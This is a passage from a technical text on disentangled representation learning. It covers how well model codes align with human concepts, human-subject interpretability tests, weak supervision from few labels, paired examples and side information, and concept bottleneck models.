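Marconato and colleagues explain alignment with a game. A person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the model's codes. Turning a knob changes that concept in an image. If they can work out which code responds, and how, they can give that code the concept's name. In practice, researchers do something similar with labelled images, looking for codes whose values match the labels.

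With the colour patches, the game fails for "pale", because no single code makes every colour paler.

Formally, each code that the person is supposed to read must have the form

mⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), nⱼ)

where h is the list of the person's concepts, π(j) is the concept that code j stands for, and nⱼ is independent noise. While that concept stays fixed, changes to anything else must leave the code alone. The function μⱼ must also be monotonic on average, which means that the code either always rises or always falls as the concept increases. Each concept in the shared vocabulary needs at least one code.

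Marconato and colleagues prove that the requirement about other changes is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is stricter because it also requires the code to be monotonic. Suppose a model encodes the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 3, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The code depends only on size and loses no information. If no other code depends on size, it would get a perfect score on MIG and on DCI disentanglement with tree-based probes. Yet the correlation between size and code is only −0.09, and a person increasing the size would see the code jump up and down and could not predict its next value.

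A code that falls as the concept increases is acceptable, but for yes-or-no concepts a reversed code can be easy to misread. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model's concepts have Latin names, and the one called "unum" (one) corresponds to the English "zero", while "nulla" corresponds to "one". The swap is consistent across the two vocabularies, so checking consistency alone does not reveal it, but a probe that matches the Latin concepts to the English ones does. Someone can then exchange the labels.

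Alignment also depends on the reader's concepts, but disentanglement does not. Suppose a model of tissue samples has one code for how far abnormal cells extend through the surface layer and another for how fast they divide. A doctor has both concepts and can name both codes. A patient may have neither concept and may want to know only how serious the condition is. If seriousness depends on both quantities, changing it changes both codes, so "seriousness" doesn't accurately describe either one. A model aligned with the patient would need a single code for seriousness, which the doctor would regard as a mixture of two concepts.

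Alignment also reduces the number of labels a person has to provide. Marconato and colleagues consider n yes-or-no concepts related to the codes by an arbitrary reversible map. Working out the map can take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples, because any combination of answers could correspond to any combination of codes. With aligned codes, seeing each concept change once is enough, so ten concepts need about ten examples instead of as many as 1,024.

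### Concepts in groups and concepts with causes

People do not always need a separate code for each concept. Under a looser condition, block-wise alignment, the person's concepts are divided into groups, and each group of codes must depend on only one group of concepts. Codes within a group can mix its concepts, as long as the person can reverse the mixture and predict how it behaves. For example, a model could encode an object's position using shifted, rotated and rescaled axes. It should not mix the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, because a change in one could then alter the codes the person uses to read the other.

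*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes some codes in a model of motion perception that looked entangled because they were equally informative about every Cartesian component of the observer's velocity. When velocity was expressed in polar coordinates, the same codes turned out to represent only speed, so someone who thinks in terms of "fast" and "slow" could name them immediately.

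The definition doesn't specify which conversions a person can follow. Marconato and colleagues mention conformal maps, which preserve angles but can bend a grid of positions into curves. Such a map may be hard to follow even if it is reversible. No formula separates easy conversions from hard ones, because difficulty depends on what the person knows and how much they can keep in mind.

Causal relations between concepts further complicate the matching. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who raises the temperature expects the codes for both temperature and colour to change. Painting the metal should change only the colour code. Block-wise alignment is enough to guarantee this, because the codes depend on the image, which already reflects the change.

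Changing a code directly can give the wrong result even when the codes are named correctly. If the model has no link between its temperature and colour codes, raising the temperature code doesn't change the colour, so a person who used the codes to ask "what if it were hotter?" would get the wrong answer. To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues add a condition called causal abstraction, which requires changes to the codes to have the same consequences as the matching changes to the person's concepts.

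Perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for understanding. People can misread an explanation through inattention or overload even when every name is right. They can also communicate when they give words slightly different meanings, and a model that sorts apples by ripeness may need to share its user's concept of red but not of blue. Alignment is harder to measure than to define. A version of DCI with linear predictors checks both parts of the basic definition, but it also penalises harmless nonlinear relationships. Marconato and colleagues know of no metric suited to grouped or causally related concepts.

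*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives another formal definition of human-interpretable concepts and conditions under which a method can provably recover them. Tests with people are still needed to find out whether they can use a model's codes.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, reversed the name transfer game by having participants change the codes and watch the image. Each participant tried to make a starting image match a target image using a control for every code, usually a slider, while the screen showed how closely the two images matched. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they understood what the controls meant.

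They used dSprites, the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set, and a data set of their own called Sinelines. Each Sinelines example is a curve of 64 points that adds a straight line to a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. On dSprites and Sinelines, a match required 90% agreement, and people could skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort. On MNIST, the thresholds were 75% and 45 seconds.

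For each of the two artificial data sets, 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk tried three models with five codes each. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, which has no penalty on its codes; a VAE; and a model that used the true factors as its codes. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7. The last column shows the total difference, in thousands, between the image and the target over the time a person spent trying.

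| Data set and model | DCI | MIG | Targets reached | Difficulty | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 56 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 60 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 24 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 164 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 60 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 52 |

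On both data sets, people reached more targets with models that had higher disentanglement scores. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 comparisons, but the evidence on the VAE was weaker.

The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but people found the dSprites one much harder. Comments from a small pilot study suggest why. On Sinelines, the VAE had one code for slope and one for height, and a participant identified both quickly. On dSprites, two codes moved the shape along diagonals, which another participant found confusing. DCI measured partial mixing in both cases, but not whether the mixing affected something people wanted to control separately.

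The table covers only three models per data set, too few to show how closely disentanglement scores track human performance. The true factors also had an advantage because people already have words for position, size and slope. Ross and colleagues did not test a perfectly disentangled model with unfamiliar factors, such as red, green and blue codes for someone trying to make a colour paler. Their results therefore suggest that disentanglement helps people understand a model when the factors are familiar, but they do not separate the effect of disentanglement from that of familiarity.

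### Digits and missing words

MNIST has no known list of factors, so DCI and MIG do not apply. Ross and colleagues gave each of five models to 15 people. Participants reached 38% of the targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE and 51% with InfoGAN, another unsupervised method. They reached 62% with β-TCVAE and 73% with a version of β-TCVAE that used labels to give the digit's identity its own control. The labelled version also had by far the lowest accumulated error, at 6.3 thousand compared with 16 to 21 thousand for the others.

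The gap between the best and worst models may be larger than these averages suggest, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to reach a single target. In a further test with ten codes, this left 42% of the people who tried the autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the labelled β-TCVAE.

Ten students also did the task while thinking aloud, and could write a label beside each control. On average, only 20% of those using the autoencoder could label a given code. Everyone using either β-TCVAE could label at least one code. Everyone who labeled the control for the digit's identity gave it nearly the same name ("number", "digit" or "class"). People agreed less on labels for the unsupervised β-TCVAE. They described one of its codes as "shrinking horizontally", "paint white" and "0-1", the last presumably because it turned a 0 into a 1.

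Even the labelled model had codes that people struggled to describe. People called one of them "curve", "TB Skew", "up down bias" and "focus up/dwn". A student using the unsupervised β-TCVAE compared the experience to a matching game in which "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". People can use such a code even when they can't easily communicate what it means, and a task that measures only speed and accuracy would not show this.

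People could also reach a target without understanding what the sliders did. They moved one slider until the agreement figure stopped rising, then went on to the next. One student could hold a conversation while doing this. Ross and colleagues considered whether people might find solutions by chance more easily with models that can draw fewer different images. This may have helped with β-TCVAE, which reconstructed digits least accurately. But people did better with the labelled version, even though it could reproduce more of the variety in the digits, and their performance improved most consistently over the session with the models they found understandable.

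A simpler task did not separate good models from bad ones. Participants looked at example images and guessed whether a hidden code was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. Comments from the pilot suggest participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the code meant. Some of the true factors were also awkward to judge, such as a wave's phase, whose lowest and highest values look almost the same.

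### Newer tests with people

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) tried the slider task on realistic faces. They asked 138 people to recreate a target face with one to ten sliders, and removed the agreement figure so that nobody could rely on it. The sliders followed the main directions of variation inside StyleGAN2, an image generator, and nobody had selected or named them by hand. With more sliders, the task was harder and people took more actions. In one version, each slider had a strip of five preview images. The previews made people's actions more purposeful, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that they improved speed or accuracy, and people still did not always understand what a slider did. Ten sliders were already challenging, so a representation with hundreds of codes would need a different kind of test.

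*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested thousands of features from six image-recognition models. The features were extracted with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

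Two of the models were trained with category labels, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 at locating the features of the larger label-trained model and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models of matching size. People's descriptions of the features also agreed more for the label-trained model, with an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the foundation models.

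Learning from human categories may have made the features more familiar, but human language alone did not, since two of the lower-scoring models had learned from images paired with text. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were. Features were easier to interpret in models whose activity was concentrated in small areas of the image, and in models that grouped images into broad categories as people do. These patterns come from only six models, so they only suggest possible causes.

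People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least when describing them. A user's sense that a code is clear is therefore weak evidence of alignment.

Colin and colleagues also checked an older test, in which people see images that activate a unit of a network and images that don't, then choose which of two new images activates it. When they replaced the informative examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. People could sometimes rule out the wrong image without knowing what the unit represented.

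### Concepts that people do not have yet

In some fields, a mismatch with people's vocabulary may be a reason to use an unsupervised method. Engineers build metamaterials from small repeating cells of stiff and soft material, and some designs block vibrations in a particular band of frequencies. Nobody has a complete list of the patterns responsible, so specialists cannot label them. A model with a separate code for each important pattern could reveal what the successful designs have in common and suggest new designs. Training the model to match engineers' existing concepts would undermine its use for finding patterns they haven't yet identified.

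Labels can also narrow what a model learns in familiar fields. People usually label photographs for a particular task, such as finding objects, and leave out details like the lighting or the style of the furniture. A model trained to match those labels may ignore the same details. An unsupervised model could still represent them. Ross and colleagues have a similar hope for unsupervised models, since much scientific and medical data has no labels, but they add that researchers must understand the resulting codes to gain insight from them.

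This is a good argument for keeping some codes free of human labels, but it does not show that an unsupervised method finds the right codes. The impossibility theorem applies to materials as much as to colour patches, so the method's assumptions still influence which patterns it separates. Those assumptions may come from ordinary images, where objects have parts and mostly stay in their own areas, and may be a poor fit for a material whose properties depend on several patterns at once. People also choose which designs to include and how to record them, so removing the labels does not remove every human bias.

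Checking the result is also difficult, because there is no list of true patterns to compute DCI from and the specialists cannot say whether a code is correct. But they could build cells that differ only in the proposed pattern and measure whether the blocked frequencies change. A change would show that the pattern matters, though another set of patterns might describe the material equally well.

One model can serve both aims. Marconato and colleagues require alignment only for the codes that a person is supposed to read, so the model can keep others for other purposes. Engineers could have aligned codes for the properties they already name and use sliders to explore the rest. If they learn to predict what a new code does, they have gained a concept and can name it. Colin and colleagues' tests suggest checking this by asking several engineers to describe the code separately, then seeing whether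 their descriptions agree and whether each engineer can locate the pattern in a design they have not seen.

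## A few labels and paired examples

The impossibility theorem covers methods that receive only the data. A small amount of extra information can be enough to choose between descriptions that fit the data equally well. This could be a few labels, pairs of images that share some factors, or details such as the time of a recording. Somebody has to decide what to label, pair or record, and that decision can bring human concepts into the model.

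### Choosing a model with 100 labels

The study of 12,000 models found that good runs exist but are hard to pick out without labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labels are needed to find them. They trained 23,040 models on dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB without labels, then scored each with MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images is 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

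Even with 100 labels, MIG and DCI ranked the models much as most of the standard metrics did on 10,000 test images. SAP was less reliable because it trains classifiers to predict each factor. In Cars3D, one factor is the type of car, which has 183 values, so 100 images cannot cover them all. SAP improved considerably with 1,000 labels.

Locatello and colleagues also degraded the labels to imitate quick annotation. They rounded each factor to at most five values, gave each label a 10% chance of being random, or kept the labels for only two factors. Rounding did not noticeably harm the rankings, and noise harmed them only a little. Labels for two factors gave a weaker but still useful ranking. The researchers therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

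The labels in these tests came from the data sets' recorded factors, not from people. Human errors are less random than the simulated ones. Someone who judges colours against a bright wall may make the same mistake every time, and a model could learn that mistake as part of the factor.

### Training on the labels

The same labels can instead guide the training. Locatello and colleagues added a penalty to the usual objective for the few labelled images:

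−Σⱼ [ yⱼ log s(μⱼ) + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − s(μⱼ)) ]

Here yⱼ is the value of factor j, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and μⱼ is the mean of code j. The logistic function s maps any number to between 0 and 1. The penalty is smallest when s(μⱼ) equals yⱼ. For an object at 0.8 on the size scale, for example, the penalty pulls the mean of the size code towards 1.39, because s(1.39) is about 0.8. The researcher chooses which code will stand for size before training, so there is no need to look for it afterwards.

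Using 90 of 100 labels for training and 10 for choosing among the trained models did better than using all 100 for choosing in 70.5% of comparisons across metrics and data sets. This fell to 67.5% with noisy labels and 64.8% with rounded ones. When only two factors had labels, the approaches tied at 50%, and training with labels did better only with 1,000 labelled images. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images, so the labels complement the unsupervised objective rather than replace it.

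In one test, disentanglement got worse when the researchers shuffled the label values of each factor, so that the smallest size might become the third, even though none of the metrics depends on order. With 100 labels, a β-VAE trained on correctly ordered labels beat one chosen by MIG 54% of the time, compared with 34% for shuffled labels. Ordered labels also push each code to rise steadily with its factor, as the previous section's definition of alignment requires.

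Using labels to choose a model differs more from using them to train one when a person's concepts are not the generative factors. Suppose someone labels the colour patches with whiteness and blackness. Every model with one code per colour channel has a MIG of zero on these labels, so MIG cannot rank these models. Choosing can only find a concept that some model has already learned. Training could pull a code towards whiteness, although a penalty on dependent codes would discourage a second code for blackness. Locatello and colleagues did not test this case, because their labels always described the data sets' generative factors.

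### Labels for a different description

In *WeLa-VAE*, Margonis, Davvetas and Klampanos (2020) tested labels that differ from the generative factors. They generated images of a blurred white spot on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels from the spot's horizontal and vertical position. In its best runs, an unsupervised β-TCVAE learned one code for each coordinate. The researchers then labelled the images by the spot's distance and direction from the top left corner, each divided into two to eight coarse bands. They trained a similar model to reproduce these labels as well as the images.

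To test whether the two codes had become distance and direction, they treated the codes as those two quantities, calculated the spot's position from them and measured the squared error. With three bands per label, the best of 50 runs had an error of 40, or about 6 pixels, while the best unsupervised run had an error of 240, or about 15 pixels. Both used the same images, so the labels had changed which description the model learned.

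They did not do so reliably. With three bands, the average error over all 50 runs was 825, compared with 436 for the unsupervised model. Two bands gave a lower average error, 255, but the best run was worse. Distance and direction are not independent on a square canvas, since the spot can be more than 64 pixels from the corner only in directions near the diagonal. The penalty on dependent codes therefore works against the labels, which may partly explain the poor results. The labels were coarse, but all 102,400 images had them, and the encoder received them as input.

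### Pairs that share some factors

People can often see that two things share a property even when they can't give that property a value. For instance, finding two photographs of people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining a scale for styles of glasses. Video also supplies pairs without annotation. In two nearby frames of a robot arm, for example, only some of the joints have moved.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained models on such pairs without specifying which factors had changed, or how many. To make a pair, they drew a value for every factor and took the matching image. They then redrew the values of a few factors, kept the rest, and took the image that matched the new set.

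Their main method, the adaptive group VAE, processes a pair as follows:

1. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for every code in both images.
2. For each code, the method calculates the KL divergence between the two resulting bell curves.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and treats every code below it as shared.
4. It replaces the two bell curves of each shared code with a single one, by averaging their means and their variances. The other codes stay as they are.
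5. The decoder rebuilds both images from these codes, and training continues as in an ordinary VAE.

Suppose two images differ only in the colour of the wall. If every code has a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence between the two images' codes is the squared difference between their means divided by 0.08.

| Code | Mean, image 1 | Mean, image 2 | Divergence | Mean used for decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
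| Position | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 for both |
| Size | −1.00 | −1.02 | 0.005 | −1.01 for both |
| Wall hue | 0.30 | 1.30 | 12.5 | 0.30 and 1.30 |

The threshold is about 6.25, so the method treats position and size as shared. Averaging them loses almost nothing here, because they had barely changed.

Suppose the size code also responds to wall hue, and changes by 0.40 between the two images. Its divergence is 2, still below the threshold, so the method averages it. The decoder then receives a size code that is off by 0.20 for each image, and the reconstructions get worse. Training can improve them by removing wall hue from the size code.

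The guess can also be wrong. If the object really had moved, and its position code had gone from 0.50 to 1.00, the divergence would be 3.1, but the method would still treat position as shared because the wall hue had changed more. The rule misses this change even though every code in the example follows a single factor, whereas Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the right number of changes once the encoder is disentangled. The rule seems safe only when there is just one real change or when all the real changes are of similar size. If the number of changed factors is known, the method can skip the threshold, leave out that many codes with the largest divergences, and average the rest.

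### What the theorem on pairs requires

Pairs help because they can distinguish between programs that single images can't. For example, the red–green program from the section on the impossibility theorem can produce a pair of patches in which green stays at 0.5 and red goes from 0.5 to 0.9, because it only has to redraw one factor. The dial program from that section can't produce this pair if it redraws only one setting, because both settings have to go from 0.50 to 0.82.

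Locatello and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem with the following conditions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and a redrawn factor has the same distribution as before.
- The function from factors to images is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- Every pair differs in the same number of factors, k, and k is known.
- For every factor i, P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0, where S and S′ are the sets of factors that two randomly drawn pairs share.

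With unlimited data, any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs has one code for each factor, even if the pairs aren't labeled with which factors changed. The codes may be in any order, and each may be a separate transformation of its factor.

The condition on S and S′ excludes factors that always change together. If every pair of apples that differs in colour also differs in softness, no two pairs can have colour alone in common. The data then provide no basis for separating colour from softness, even if a shopper has a word for each.

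The condition also excludes pairs in which very few factors change, even though the method did best in experiments when changes were sparse. If k of d factors change in each pair, any two shared sets overlap in at least d − 2k factors. 3D Shapes has six factors, so if only one changes per pair, the overlap is at least four. The theorem requires two shared sets that overlap in a single factor, so k would have to be at least three. Three or more shared sets can narrow the overlap down to one factor even when k is 1, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. Locatello and colleagues concede that real data may not meet their assumptions, and use the proof mainly to guide the design of the method.

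### Results with pairs, and who chooses them

The experiments compared 6,000 models trained with pairs, some with extra information about the changes, against 9,000 unsupervised models on five data sets, including MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. The adaptive methods consistently beat the unsupervised models, and were still competitive when the researchers used full labels to choose the best unsupervised models. The researchers needed no labels to choose among the adaptive runs, because models with a lower reconstruction error on the pairs tended to be more disentangled.

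Specifying which factors had changed between paired examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. An older method that requires this information generally did better than the adaptive one on MPI3D when exactly one factor had changed and that factor was specified. When several had changed but only one was specified, the older method treated the rest as shared and its performance fell. Noting only the most obvious difference between two pictures could therefore do more harm than noting none.

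The codes were also useful for later tasks. In one test, a classifier learned to predict one factor from images in which another never varied, and was then tested on images in which it did. For example, every training object might be red and the test objects other colours. The classifier lost some accuracy but still did far better than guessing from the overall frequencies, and more disentangled representations tended to lose less. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the study of 12,000 models could provide.

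All of these pairs came from a list of known factors, including those in MPI3D, where every photograph has a record of the robot's settings. The model did not see the list, but the list determined what could stay the same within a pair. Other people could make different pairs from the same images. In the colour table in the opening section, pure red and pale red differ in whiteness but not in hue or blackness, and pale red and pale green differ only in hue. In terms of colour channels, each pair differs in two of the three. If someone collects many such pairs, a method that expects one change at a time should prefer hue, whiteness and blackness. Pairs from someone who adjusts one channel at a time should lead it to red, green and blue. (The theorem covers only the channels, because whiteness and blackness are not independent.)

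### Consistency and restrictiveness

People also disagree about what a label or a pair guarantees, partly because "the code stands for size" can mean two things. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, separate them. A code is consistent with size if the size never changes while the code stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the code alone changes nothing but size. Formally, code i is consistent with factor i when

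E ‖ sᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − sᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ) ‖² = 0

where sᵢ is the factor's value in the generated image, and z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ are two random draws of all the other codes. For restrictiveness, one redraws code i instead and checks that the other factors stay the same. Disentanglement requires both.

Suppose a model has two codes, a and b, and draws objects by the rule

size = a  hue = b + 90° × a

The size stays fixed when a is fixed, so a is consistent with size. But raising a by 1 also turns the hue by 90 degrees, so a is not restricted to size. Code b is restricted to hue, because changing it affects only the hue. It is not consistent with hue, though, because the same value of b gives different hues at different sizes.

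Labels for size cannot rule this model out. If b is spread evenly around the colour circle, so is the hue, whatever the size. The model therefore produces exactly the same labelled images as one in which b alone sets the hue. Yet its size control also changes the object's colour. Shu and colleagues prove what each kind of supervision guarantees, provided the model reproduces the supervised data exactly.

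| Supervision | What a person provides | Guarantee for the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labels | Its value in each image | Consistency |
| Matched pairs that share the factor | Two images with the same value | Consistency |
| Matched pairs that change the factor | Two images that differ in nothing else | Restrictiveness |
| Ranked pairs | Which of two images has the higher value | Consistency |

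Pairs that differ only in size would exclude the faulty model, because its own versions of these pairs would also differ in hue.

A set of rules combines the guarantees. If one group of codes is consistent with its factors, the remaining codes are restricted to theirs. If a model is consistent for size and hue together, and for hue and shape together, it is consistent for hue alone. If every code is consistent with its own factor, the whole model is disentangled, so each person on a team could supply pairs for one factor and the team would still obtain a full guarantee. Unlike the theorem on unlabelled pairs, these results allow correlated factors, but someone has to know which factor each pair concerns.

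Ranked pairs also make the code meet the alignment condition on order, an advantage the table does not show. A model can match people's rankings only if its code rises whenever the factor rises. Pairs with equal sizes would still allow the scrambled size code from the previous section. But ranking works only for properties that have an order, so it can't be used for shape.

Shu and colleagues tested the guarantees with generative adversarial networks. Across 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, supervising a property for a particular factor generally improved that property. Supervising every factor with pairs or rankings gave consistently high MIG on five data sets. Models supervised for only one property usually acquired the other as well. The theory does not predict this, so it must come from the networks' inductive bias, which may also explain why earlier researchers believed that labels for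 one factor were enough to disentangle it. Anyone who relies on this bias should check both properties, which requires only pairs, not factor values.

Matched pairs can teach a model a concept that nobody has named, such as a style of glasses, but they can also teach it attributes that the people choosing the pairs didn't intend. If people who match faces by glasses also tend to pair faces of similar age, a model trained to reproduce their pairs may also encode age.

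### Time, class and other side information

Side information can separate factors even when it describes none of them. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, introduced the identifiable VAE, in which each example comes with an observed variable u, such as a time segment or a class label. The prior over the codes now depends on u:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × … × p(z_d | u)

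The factors have to be independent for each value of u, but may be correlated overall.

For example, suppose a recording has three segments and two independent normal factors, a and b. Both factors have a variance of 1 in the first segment. The variance of a rises to 4 in the second, and the variance of b rises to 4 in the third. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first segment, because the cloud of points is round. In the second segment, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, so a method that requires independence in every segment can reject the rotation. If both variances had risen together, the cloud would have stayed round and the extra segments would not have helped.

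The theorem requires dm + 1 values of u whose effects differ enough to make a certain matrix invertible, where d is the number of factors and m is how many numbers describe the way each factor's distribution depends on u. For five factors, that means at least 6 values of u if only the variances change, and 11 if both the means and variances do. Under some further smoothness conditions, the model recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The function from factors to data can be almost any smooth one, as long as different factor values give different data.

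An important exception is when the factors are normal and only their means change between segments. Each segment is then a round cloud in a different place, and the theorem cannot remove the rotation. A class label that shifts every factor's mean without changing its spread is therefore not enough.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. The researchers later found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the claim. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the remaining guarantee assumes unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the codes, and training that finds the best possible solution.

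The person who chooses u influences which factors the model can separate, often without having any of them in mind. For medical scans, the patient's age could help separate bone density from muscle mass if the two change with age in different ways, but it could not separate two features that are unrelated to age. Using the make of the scanner as u would favour differences between machines, which a doctor would rather ignore. The factors also need to be independent once u is known. Height and foot length do not meet this condition when u is age, because they are still correlated among people of the same age.

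*Concept Modulation Models* puts such results into a common framework. An observed attribute selects a setting, the setting fixes the distribution of some hidden "concepts", and the concepts produce the data. ("Concept" here means a hidden variable, whether or not anyone has a name for it.) The main tool is the attribute potential, which compares the distribution under attribute a with the one under a reference attribute a₀:

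log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

Anything the attribute does not affect cancels out. In the three-segment example, the potential between the segment with equal variances and the one where a varies more is 0.375a² − 0.69, which does not involve b. After a rotation, the same potential involves both coordinates and their product, and independent codes cannot produce that product term. The factors are identifiable when every change of description that preserves all the observed potentials and keeps the model within its class is harmless.

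The same potentials determine what the model can predict about new attributes. Two models can match on every condition in the data and still make different predictions for a new one. Their predictions are certain to match only if the relation between their potentials also holds for the new condition. The framework covers identifiable VAEs, models of interventions and models of how cells respond to treatments, but each kind of model still needs a separate argument that the observed attributes vary enough.

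### Robots, microscopes and video

Recent tests come closer to practical use, though the most detailed one still relies on simulated images. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the six joint angles of a robot arm from pictures taken by two virtual cameras. CRL stands for causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables and the causal links between them. Their side information was several collections of images, each made with a different distribution for one joint. The table shows a typical error in degrees, calculated from the squared errors averaged over the joints. The RoboPEPP method was trained on labelled poses.

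| Method | Share of poses labelled for training | Mean squared error (rad²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acartürk and colleagues | None | 0.105 | 19° |
| RoboPEPP | 1% | 0.153 | 22° |
| RoboPEPP | 5% | 0.081 | 16° |
| RoboPEPP | 10% | 0.048 | 13° |
| RoboPEPP | 100% | 0.006 | 4° |

The method without training labels thus falls between RoboPEPP with 1% and with 5% of the labels (about 6,500 poses). The researchers still used 1,000 further labelled samples to convert each code into an angle. They also chose to vary one joint at a time when collecting the images, so the joints became the factors. Someone who cared about the height of the hand could have varied that instead.

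Acartürk and colleagues then used continuous simulated video, in which other joints moved along with the target joint and consecutive frames were nearly identical. Here they aimed only to gather the information about the joints into a chosen block of codes, without requiring any single code to represent the elbow or the wrist. In a model with 32 codes, the block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the special training. All 32 codes together explained 67%, so the block held most of the model's information about the joints.

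For real images, the supervision usually has to come from other data. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trains a model with weak supervision on simple artificial textures with known factors, then transfers it to real microscope images, where the factors are unknown. The designer of the textures therefore decides which distinctions the model learns first, and a biologist may need others.

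*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* reports that current methods often fall short on real-world sequences. Its benchmark evaluates them without manual annotation by using a vision-language model to label the data. On two simulated data sets, the rankings of methods based on the model's labels matched those based on the true labels almost perfectly. This is encouraging for distinctions with common names, such as wall colour, but it is weaker evidence for real video, where the labels are imperfect and the model's vocabulary may differ from that of the person who uses the codes.

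## Concept bottleneck models and leakage

The labels in the previous section mostly described factors that a program had used to make the images. People can also label the concepts they use to reason about a task, and a designer can then force a model to base its answer on those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone.

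### Two steps and three ways to train them

A network g turns an input x into k concept predictions, and a smaller network f turns those predictions into an answer. Each training example comes with the correct answer y and a label cⱼ for every concept. Joint training minimises this quantity, added up over the examples:

L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

The first term is the error on the answer, the second is the error on the concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer doesn't have to match the concepts. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels, then fits f to g's predictions. Independent training fits g the same way but fits f to the true concept values.

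Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee models graded the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint and similar signs. The bird models identified which of 200 species a photograph showed, using 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, wrong answers |
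|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2 to 7 percentage points. Concepts were also much easier to recover from the bottleneck models, which got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network. On the knee task, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network, which offsets some of the cost of labelling.

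The labels also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. Several species share a concept like "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and a model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

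### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can correct that one prediction, and f then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using stored labels instead of live users. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, as expected, because its second step had learned from true values.

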